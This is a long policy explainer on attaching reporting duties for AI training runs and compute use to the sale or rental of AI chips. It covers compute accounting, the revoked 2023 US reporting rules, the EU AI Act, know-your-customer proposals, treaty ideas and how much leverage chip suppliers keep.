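# Reporting AI training runs and compute use as a condition of buying AI chips

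## What would a chip buyer have to report?

A reporting condition on AI chips is a term of their sale or rental. The recipient (a state, a company or the owner of a data center) may have the chips, or large amounts of time on them, only if it reports on the large AI models it trains, on how it uses the computing power, or on both. If the reports do not arrive, the government or company that controls the sale can withhold further chips. The idea builds on a reporting rule that the US government ordered in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025. That rule relied on the government's power over companies on its own soil. The newer proposals borrow its reporting requirements but make them a condition of buying chips.

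### Chips, clusters and operations

An AI chip is a processor that does very many multiplications and additions in parallel. One chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster, with a network fast enough for all of them to work on a single job. Many developers rent the cluster by the hour from a cloud company, which keeps the hardware. US documents call this infrastructure as a service. In the definition the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed, the customer runs its own software, including the operating system, but typically controls little of the underlying hardware. So the company that owns the chips is often not the one using them, and it may be unable to see what the user's software is doing.

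The same AI chips are used for both training and inference, and either can keep a big cluster busy. In training, which takes days to months, the developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. In inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks.

The unit of account is the operation (FLOP, for floating-point operation), one arithmetic step such as an addition. A model's training compute is the total number of operations that went into training it. Nobody tallies the steps one by one. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide to checks that the US export-control agency could put in place within about a year, give the formula a cloud company would use:

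operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of their peak rate that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

NVIDIA lists a peak rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the faster of two versions of its H100 chip, using 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. According to a note on the NVIDIA datasheet, this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. Without the shortcut, the rate is half as high. The preliminary table that NVIDIA (2022) published when it announced the chip has the same ratio, about 1,000 trillion without sparsity and 2,000 trillion with it. The usable peak is therefore about 990 trillion. If a large run achieves 40% of that, which is a reasonable assumption, each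 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

At that rate, 50,000 chips together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second. They reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 order, after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days. Either way, the cloud company's bill shows about 69 million chip-hours.

Avellar and Grunewald would let a cloud company that cannot measure utilization estimate its total operations from billed chip-hours and a default utilization figure, or from power consumption. For the same 69 million chip-hours, a default of 30% gives about 7.4 × 10^25 operations, which is under the 10^26 threshold, and a default of 50% gives about 1.2 × 10^26, which is over it, although the chips did the same work. The number format also matters, because an H100 handles 8-bit numbers at twice the 16-bit rate and the Commerce Department's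 definition counts any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers equally, however short the numbers are. A run that used 8-bit numbers throughout, at the same utilization, would cross 10^26 in 29 days. A total is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the chip model, number format and utilization.

Rules can also set a compute threshold based on capacity, meaning how much computing a set of chips could do, whether or not they are in use. US export controls measure capacity by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

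### A notice about a run and a return about a period

"Reporting" can mean two different documents. A training-run notification covers a single run above the threshold, whether it is planned, under way or finished. A compute-use report covers who used the chips over a period of time, how much they used them and for what kind of work, whether or not anyone trained a large model.

The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 for US cloud companies with foreign customers is a fairly detailed model for the notification. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024), a report would have identified the customer or its beneficial owner, the means and source of payment, and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. It would also have given the training run's estimated number of operations,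 its expected start and completion dates, the model of the main AI chip, and cybersecurity practices. The cloud company would have had to file within 15 days of the transaction or of knowing about it, and "knowledge" would have included awareness of a high probability. The department estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems low for anything beyond copying figures out of a contract.

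The timing of a notice matters as much as its contents. A later proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, would have required companies to report every quarter on the quarter just ended and on their plans for the following six months (Federal Register, 2024). The 58-day run could start and finish within a single quarter, so without advance reporting of plans, the government might learn of it only after the model existed.

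Avellar and Grunewald propose a compute-use report, filed twice a year, in which each cloud company lists the total operations it supplied to each customer, supported by billing and utilization records. The company adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the sum with the chip-hours it billed, so that a job missing from one record shows up in the other. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment sent to BIS, Heim and Egan (2023) suggest a lighter report for customers below the threshold. Every six months, it would give the amount of computing power contracted to each geographic region. That would be enough to notice a surge of small jobs from one country without listing individual customers.

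The half-yearly return and the notice of a training run cannot replace each other. Suppose the 10,000-chip version of the run begins on January 1. The customer's first half-yearly return shows about 6.3 × 10^25 operations and the second about 3.7 × 10^25. Both totals are below 10^26, and a reader could not tell from either that the work was for one model. A customer who runs inference for millions of users, however, may pass 10^26 in a half-year without training anything, and would have no training run to report.

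Each document would plausibly hold the fields below. Nixon Peabody does not list the number of chips or the site among the fields for the 2024 cloud proposal, but a chip supplier would have good reason to ask for them.

| Field | Training-run notification | Compute-use report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | Estimated total for the run | Total per customer for the period |
| Dates | Expected start and finish | The reporting period |
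| Chips | Model and number in the run | Number installed, chip-hours, utilization |
| Site | Data center or centers hosting the run | Every data center the return covers |
| Developer | Who is training the model and will hold its weights | Only where the developer is also a customer |
| Customer | Who is paying, and who ultimately owns that company | Each customer above a set size |
| Purpose | Broad type of model | Broad type of work, such as training or inference |
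| Security measures | Protection of the run and the weights | Little or nothing |

If a notice includes the chip count, a reader can check whether its figures are consistent. For example, if a developer reported 10^26 operations on 10,000 H100s in 58 days, the chips would have needed to run at about twice their 16-bit peak. Either the chip count or the dates are wrong, or the developer counted operations differently from other developers. A notice with consistent figures may still be false.

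### Who would file

The chip owner, the cloud company or the model developer could be required to report, and each knows different things. The owner knows how many chips it has and where they are. The cloud company knows its customers, their payments and the chip-hours they use. Only the developer knows for certain which of those hours went into which model.

Under the 2024 BIS proposal, developers would have reported on training, the security of their weights and safety tests, while anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough cluster would have reported its existence, location and total computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, prefer the cloud company as the main filer. They model this on banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their clients are. A cloud company would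 collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, a high-level account of what the customer wants the computing power for and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it. This is attractive because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out total operations without looking at a customer's data or code.

Egan and Heim concede that a customer's statement of planned use is difficult to verify, since training and inference both take intensive computing and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to inspect the workload. They suggest starting from the type of cluster, how its chips are networked and the hours used, which tend to differ with the purpose. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a longer study of cloud providers' role, treats identity verification, workload classification and compute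 accounting as separate tasks. This separation is useful because a cloud company is well placed to verify identities and account for compute, but depends largely on what the customer tells it to classify workloads.

Resale adds another step to reporting. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, a foreign reseller of US cloud services would have had 15 days to report to its American provider, which would then have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. A company that trains its own model on its own chips in its own building is at once the owner, the developer and the operator (the party that runs the data center and controls its software). Egan and Heim raise the possibility of bringing such in-house computing into the scheme. No outside firm would have billing records to check the company's report against, so a verifier (anyone who has to check the report without trusting the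 operator) would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

### How the duty attaches to a sale

The most direct route is an export license. Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS can already make limits on cloud access a condition of a license for AI chips. They consider a cap on the number of operations that a foreign cloud company may supply to customers outside the United States. The company would then use the twice-yearly return to show that it had stayed under the cap. BIS could check compliance itself or leave that to the exporter or to accredited private auditors, though no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

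A seller can also write the reporting duty into its sales contract, with or without government backing. Long supply chains make this difficult. Some buyers get their chips directly from NVIDIA, but others go through server builders, or through distributors who sell to a scattered network of resellers. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, so each resale would have to repeat the clause. US export law reaches further in principle, because foreign resellers remain liable under it, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone can trace chips through foreign companies' records without cooperation from those companies' governments.

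Cloud terms of service give the supplier the most control because it keeps the chips. Heim and Egan stress that a cloud company can restrict or shut off access at any stage, whereas an exporter cannot change how a buyer uses chips after delivery. If a customer stops reporting in the third week of a 58-day training run, the cloud company can deny it access for the remaining five weeks or so.

Governments could instead agree among themselves to require reports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an agreement modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate their export controls on military and dual-use goods. Chip exports would be accompanied by end-use and end-user reporting and inspections of major buyers, and each country would keep its own enforcement powers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) begins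 with large compute providers reporting the locations of their AI data centers to their own national regulators.

The routes would probably combine. A license can require the exporter to put a reporting clause in its contract, and that clause can require a cloud company to put another in its terms of service.

### Where the chips are and what they do

Many conditions on chip sales require the chips to stay in the country or building to which the seller sent them. Conditions on use are far harder to check. Avellar and Grunewald sort their methods into three groups, according to whether they establish where the chips are, who has acquired or can access them, or what the computing power is for. To check location, an inspector can read serial numbers, an agency can demand that the owner ship back a randomly chosen chip within a day or two, or a trusted server can time how long a chip takes to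 answer a signal. Avellar and Grunewald rate all of these as highly effective. They have two methods for checking use, and they rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low and auditing the operations a cloud company has supplied as medium. The ratings are their own judgment and do not come from trials, but the gap is what one would expect, since the chips in the 50,000-chip run could pass every location check on each of the 58 days.

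*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more generally that export controls presuppose that someone can verify how chips are used after the sale, but provide no way to do so. Heim and Egan likewise find no control over use once a chip is sold, but some control over rented chips when the cloud company can see how much compute each customer uses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule of November 2026, contains both types of condition. One requires a license for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion. The other applies to data centers anywhere that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the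 second condition can take effect long after delivery, when a data center takes on new customers, even though no chip has moved. Its threshold is 12 million TPP, the capacity of about 760 H100s. BIS calls this an end-use control, but apart from an exemption for commercial recommender systems, it depends on who the customer is. It would not apply to a 10^26-operation run for a company headquartered anywhere else.

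## What did the 2023 US reporting rule require, and what survives of it?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety and security, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 created two reporting duties with separate legal bases, one for US companies that trained very large models or owned very large computing clusters, and one for US cloud companies whose foreign customers trained such models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before either duty had become a final rule. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sent one mandatory survey and published two proposed rules.

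### The duty on developers and cluster owners

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Because a developer can't be sure before training whether a model will be that capable, the order also set an interim threshold. Until the Commerce Department replaced it, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

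For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100, a training run would reach it in about 69,000 chip-hours, or just under three days on 1,000 chips. The order gives no reason for the lower threshold, but its drafters presumably thought a biological model could be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general language model.

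A developer above the threshold had to report its current and planned training activities and how it protected them against intruders. It also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them and how they were secured, as well as the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Until the government's standards institute issued guidance on such tests, the developer had to include the results of any it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication.

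The order used compute to decide who had to report, but most of what they had to report was about security and testing. None of the required items was a count of operations, a number of chips or a completion date. BIS could have asked for these in follow-up questions, but a chip supplier who copied the order's list would get a report with little to check against a data center's records.

A separate duty was to report the existence, location and computing power of large clusters. Under the interim definition, a cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

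Reaching the order's reporting threshold takes about 101,000 H100s, measured with 16-bit numbers and no sparsity. But the order counted integer or floating-point operations without specifying the length of the numbers, and with 8-bit numbers about 50,500 chips are enough. If the owner also counts the sparsity shortcut, the figure drops to about 25,000. Two owners of identical 30,000-chip clusters could therefore have disagreed in good faith about whether they had to file.

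The 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier example falls just short of the threshold even when counted in 8-bit operations, at 9.9 × 10^19 per second. Yet it can complete a 10^26-operation run in 58 days at 16 bits. The developer would have had to report that run, but the owner could have argued that the cluster did not count. This is a weakness, because the government could have used a list of clusters to check developers' notices independently.

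### Why the government could ask

The order based these two duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that US industry can supply the national defense. The act lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of what the industrial base can do. BIS argued in its September 2024 Federal Register proposal that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already building AI models into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies were developing the most capable models, how reliable those models were, and whether an adversary could disable or steal them.

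That argument supports a survey of industry, and the reporting duty resembled one. Neither the order nor the proposal gave BIS the power to stop a training run or require approval for one. The act also allows the government to inspect premises and records, but the proposed procedure consisted of emails and written answers.

The proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A foreign company that bought 50,000 H100s and trained a model on them in its own country would not have had to report to BIS. A reporting condition on chip sales is meant to cover such companies.

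### From one survey to quarterly filing

BIS sent its mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The September proposal would have made this one-time survey a regular requirement. Companies that had already answered in full would have reported only what had changed.

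The proposal also altered several of the order's definitions:

| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General threshold | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Same figure, left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second, without sparsity |
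| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster site | A single data center | No such condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months |

Excluding sparsity would have settled one dispute over how to count operations. A note in the proposal would have settled another by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a developer could not halve its total by counting the pair as one. The proposal left open how to account for the length of the numbers. Dropping the single-site condition would have brought in clusters spread over several linked buildings, and raising the network speed threshold would have exempted some clusters with slower networks. BIS did not give a reason for either change.

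The order's threshold applied to a model, while the proposed rule's applied to a training run, and this difference could have mattered. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stops, and later continues with another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the order's threshold of 10^26. The model would pass the proposal's threshold only if the two stages counted as one run. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and included later stages such as fine-tuning, but it did not say whether to add the stages together. A supplier writing its own condition would do better to count all the operations used to train the model.

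By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS to say whether it had anything to report. If it did, BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would get 14 days to complete an incomplete response and seven to clarify an unclear one. After a quarter in which it had something to report, the company would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new before it could stop emailing BIS.

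If the 58-day run had begun on May 1 and ended on June 28, a company that had planned it by April 15 would have mentioned it in that day's email. If BIS had taken a week to send its questions, the answers would have been due on May 22, three weeks into the run, and a round of corrections could have taken until June. If the company had instead decided on the run on April 20, the first email to mention it would have been due on July 15, more than two weeks after training had finished. Few companies assign 50,000 chips to a job at such short notice, so this gap is probably narrow in practice. But a company could have claimed a late decision, and BIS would have had trouble disproving it.

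BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds in September 2024, and that all or virtually all models then in use had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It put the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if 15 had to report.

### The cloud provision

The order's other duty extended a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Its legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The concern was that foreign hackers could rent American servers, use them to train a model that helped with their attacks, and move on before investigators identified them.

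US cloud companies would have had to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The interim test for such a model was narrower than the one for domestic developers. Training had to both require more than 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster in a single data center capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer's 58-day run on 50,000 H100s would arguably not have been reportable, because the cluster was too small. The test also had no lower threshold for biological models.

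The Department of Commerce's proposed rule of January 29, 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, did not set a threshold. The department would have published the technical conditions later and updated them as technology changed. The fields and the 15-day deadline described earlier come from this proposal, and its definition of a reportable deal is also useful to anyone drafting a condition on chips.

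A "covered transaction" was one that "results or could result" in the training of such a model by or for a foreign person. The examples in the rule show how far this went:

- A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, and it has reason to believe that the foreign company will spend them on a large training run. It has to report.
- A US company agrees to train a model that is below the conditions. During training, changes in the procedure or new findings about the model's capabilities suggest that it will meet them. The deal becomes reportable at that point.
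- A US company trains a model for a foreign customer on computers that stand in a third company's building. The company doing the training reports, and the owner of the building does not.

The second example addresses a problem for any compute threshold. Developers change their plans, so a notice filed only when a contract is signed would soon be out of date. The rule would also have required a cloud company to correct an inaccurate report within 15 days of learning about the error, and to answer the department's further questions within 15 days.

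The timing was in some ways better than in the BIS proposal for domestic developers. The reporting period would have started with the transaction, and customers usually have to reserve a large cluster before they can use it. If signing the contract counts as the transaction, the government could have received a training run's expected start and completion dates before the run began.

A cloud company's report would also have had to describe how the trained weights were stored and who could access them, and list any incidents in the past four years that had led to unauthorized access to model weights or source code. It is unclear how a company that only rents out machines would know all of this about its customer. The company would have had to ask the customer, then certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete".

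The rule tied reporting directly to supply only for foreign resellers of US cloud services. If a reseller did not comply and did not fix the problem after a warning, its American provider would have had to suspend service until it received adequate assurances. Violations could also bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 69 million chip-hours in the 10^26-operation run would cost about $139 million, so the maximum civil penalty would be about $278 million. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both.

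This makes the cloud proposal the nearest existing model for a reporting duty on chip recipients. It applied to foreign users, covered particular training runs, and let the supplier cut off a reseller that would not report. But the foreign customer would not have filed anything, and the rule would not have covered a foreign data center that had bought its own chips unless it was reselling a US company's service. A condition of sale would have to place the duty on the data center's owner, who may have no assets or staff within reach of a US court, unlike a US cloud company.

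### What ended in January 2025

The comment period closed in April 2024 for the cloud proposal and on October 11, 2024 for the BIS proposal. The revocation came a little over three months later. The quarterly filings, a standing register of large clusters, and reporting by cloud companies on their foreign customers' training runs never began.

The January 2024 survey did take place, but outsiders can't tell how useful it was. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. Anyone designing a reporting condition on chip purchases would find it helpful to know how many companies replied, whether their figures were comparable and what BIS did with them.

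AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the cloud rule, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The rule's requirement to verify foreign customers' identities came from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which the revocation left in place, while its requirement to report training runs came from the revoked order. The Commerce Department could therefore still try to finalize the identity requirement, but it would probably need a new instruction from the president to finalize the reporting requirement.

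### The notices that exist now

The clearest requirement in force to report training runs is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model passes this threshold or it becomes known that it will. The duty has applied since August 2025.

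The 50,000-chip cluster passes 10^25 operations on the sixth day of its 58-day run. Even a developer who did not foresee this would have to notify by about day 20. In most cases the notice should come sooner because developers allocate computing power in advance, as the Act's preamble also notes.

The notice can be short. It must show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means giving an estimate of its training compute. The developer can also argue that the model nonetheless does not pose systemic risk. Other details, including training time, computing resources and known or estimated energy consumption, go into technical documentation that the Commission can request. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has reported, it can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk.

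For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models, restricting their access to the EU market and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than those BIS would have had under its 2024 proposal.

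However, the Act applies to models that developers place on the EU market. A company that trains a model in the Gulf or Southeast Asia and never offers it in Europe has no reason to notify Brussels, whoever supplied its chips. The EU's leverage comes from access to its customers, so it has little force against a state that wants a model for its own use.

The 10^26 threshold survives in state law, but with different duties attached. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models above that threshold and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send that office regular summaries of their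 assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could give the state some information about a model before its release. The law does not require developers to report that a training run is planned or under way, or how many operations it used. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

These state duties may not last. The consultancy EY describes a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would override state laws on the development of AI models. It would instead require outside audits, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but these requirements do not include giving notice of training runs.

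Federal policy has moved away from using compute as the trigger. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The National Security Agency makes the formal decision, as reported in Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Testing a model reveals more about its dangers than counting the operations used to train it, but testing requires an existing model, so the process cannot single out a planned training run.

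Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord of September 2026, but it does not replace the 2023 rule. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation.

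*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. The companies are to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor might well look at training records, but the companies have not committed to telling the government about a training run before, during or after it. The commitments also don't cover what Nvidia's customers do with the chips it sells them.

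## Why tie reporting to chip supply, and would the leverage last?

Nvidia sells chips all over the world, and a US reporting law would bind only some of its customers. A condition of sale could bind any of them, wherever they are, because it relies on their wanting the chips. How well it works depends on how much the buyer needs the next delivery.

### From a concentrated industry to a condition of sale

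The argument for tying reporting to chip supply starts from how few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, one company supplies about 86% of these chips, known as AI accelerators. Taiwan's TSMC does roughly 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and three companies make the fast memory itself. Nuclear technology is less concentrated. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

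Nvidia's share is probably below 86% by now. In *AI chips*, its running collection of estimates, the research group Epoch AI puts third-quarter 2026 shipments of Google's TPU chips at the equivalent of 2 million H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million for the year, an average of just under 6 million a quarter. Google and Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, are also American companies, so a condition in US export law could cover both TPUs and Nvidia's chips. If only Nvidia required reporting in its contracts, some customers would presumably switch to its rivals.

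Large training runs need so many chips that a major supplier is likely to notice the purchase. The 58-day run takes 50,000 H100s, and a buyer can hardly collect that many unnoticed. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is today. Nvidia's 2026 output would fill 460 clusters of that size, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. More and more buyers will therefore be able to pass a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations. But few companies or states could buy enough chips and power for the very largest runs. Belfield, extrapolating past growth, thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 operations is possible by 2030, which would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power.

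Tying reporting to chip sales can also cover foreign companies that train models at home for their own use, which American and EU reporting rules don't reach. A company that wants chips can agree before delivery to send notices, keep records and admit inspectors, none of which a foreign government could otherwise demand. After delivery it has less reason to agree to anything, so the supplier has to settle the terms in advance, including how the reporting threshold may change.

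Controlling supply may also simplify the diplomacy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that export controls keep AI computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to take part in a monitoring system.

### Who the proposals would bind

Several proposals use access to computing power as an incentive, but only some of them concern people who buy chips.

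In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for cloud customers. Cloud companies would track each customer's computing use and start identity checks before the customer crossed a set threshold. The threshold could start at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time, and government and industry would review it regularly. Cloud companies would keep records on every customer above the threshold but would report to the government only those who matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. A well-known company with clear finances could therefore cross the threshold without being reported.

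Heim and Egan's comment to BIS two months later also deals with cloud access to controlled chips and puts no duty on chip buyers. They support the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order and propose barring US cloud companies from supplying computing power above it to organizations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties under special export restrictions. They advise against barring whole countries at that stage. Because a customer could split a job among several cloud companies, they suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let the companies identify heavy users they share without revealing their other customers.

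Egan and Heim mention that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted the United States to sell its most advanced chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards. Belfield's version is much fuller and, of the proposals here, comes closest to a reporting condition on chip purchases. Within a country, the government would let a company accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run only if the company accepted oversight. The company would have to give notice of planned runs, and over time auditors would also receive detailed, anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers.

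Belfield then extends this to trade between states through a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member states would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that did not meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. A company's access to chips would therefore depend on its government's compliance. The company would report to its own country's regulators, so the supplier's government would not necessarily see the reports. Belfield puts the agreement last, after a chip registry, a chain of custody and security features built into the chips.

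Other proposals attach conditions to the hardware. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would have BIS lower the number of chips a firm may receive each year under one license exception, but keep the current cap for chips with features that help detect smuggling or hinder misuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would give chipmakers wider market access if they built in tamper-resistant modules that governments could audit. Both proposals put the main burden on the chipmaker and don't depend on the buyer reporting a training run.

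Treaty proposals place the duty on states. Under *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and coordinate export controls so that nonmembers could not undercut them. They would also monitor large cloud companies, but the proposal does not specify a requirement to report training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require each party to report any run above a "Monitored Threshold" before it starts, and inspectors would have to approve it. Runs above a higher "Strict Threshold" would be banned, with some exceptions.

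| Proposal | Who takes on the duty | Notice of a training run | Main sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Know-your-customer scheme | Cloud companies, for large customers | Only for high-risk customers | Loss of cloud access |
| Domestic chip-access rule | Developers that accumulate chips | Before the run | Halted run, penalties, no more chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-importing states | Through each state's own rules | No large chip imports |
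| Conditional export cap | Chipmakers | None | Lower cap on exports |
| Chips for Peace framework | Member states | None specified | Expulsion, loss of chips |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Treaty parties | Before the run | Refusal of approval, or an order to pause |

### What the supplier can still withhold

A cloud customer who stops reporting can lose access at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how, when export controls applied to certain AI models in 2026, companies that used them through the major cloud platforms all lost access at the same time. Exemptions for trusted partners in June then showed that a government can restore access selectively. A cloud company could cut off and restore access to rented chips in much the same way.

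Even so, a cut-off may only delay a training run. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so a customer who loses a cluster in the third week can resume if it finds a comparable one. Heim and Egan warn that if the United States acts alone, customers may move to less regulated countries. For now they would probably struggle to find 50,000 chips there at short notice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power.

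The supplier has less leverage over a company that owns its chips. The 50,000 H100s keep working whether or not the company reports, and they could complete a 10^26-operation run six times a year. The supplier can still refuse future sales, technical support and permission to re-export.

Future sales matter most, because the world's stock of computing power is growing so fast. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and no chip ever wears out, the past year's sales make up 60% of the computing power sold to date, and the past two years' make up 84%. A buyer who owns 5% of the total and receives nothing more would have 2% after one year and 0.8% after two. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* also says the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock. Because of this growth, Belfield considers advanced chips hard to stockpile, and a company without access to new ones can't stay at the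 frontier for long.

But the buyer falls behind only relative to others. It still has as many chips as before, and with better algorithms it can train a better model on them each year. A company that sells AI services against well-supplied competitors could hardly accept falling behind, but a state that wants one model for its intelligence service might accept it easily. A supplier may care more about the state's model than about the company's.

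The other two levers, support and re-export licenses, are weaker. Without software updates, spare parts and visiting engineers, a large cluster would gradually become less reliable, but the owner could keep using its existing software and take parts from broken machines. The lack of support would probably take many months to stop a training run. Withholding a re-export license would hardly affect a company unless it wanted to resell its chips or move them between countries.

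Belfield describes a way to give the seller control closer to a cloud company's. A small additional processor on each chip would need a regularly renewed digital certificate, and without one the chip would slow down or stop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that developing built-in enforcement and similar mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On those estimates, a seller could rely on it in the early 2030s at the earliest, and the millions of chips already delivered would not have it.

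### Chinese chips and the next generation

The supplier's leverage also depends on the buyer having no other source of chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how power over a chokepoint tends to fade. Restrictions hurt at first, because buyers can't quickly find and test new suppliers, but over time they encourage stockpiling, substitution and rival industries. O'Keefe concedes that if China builds an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" unless China joined.

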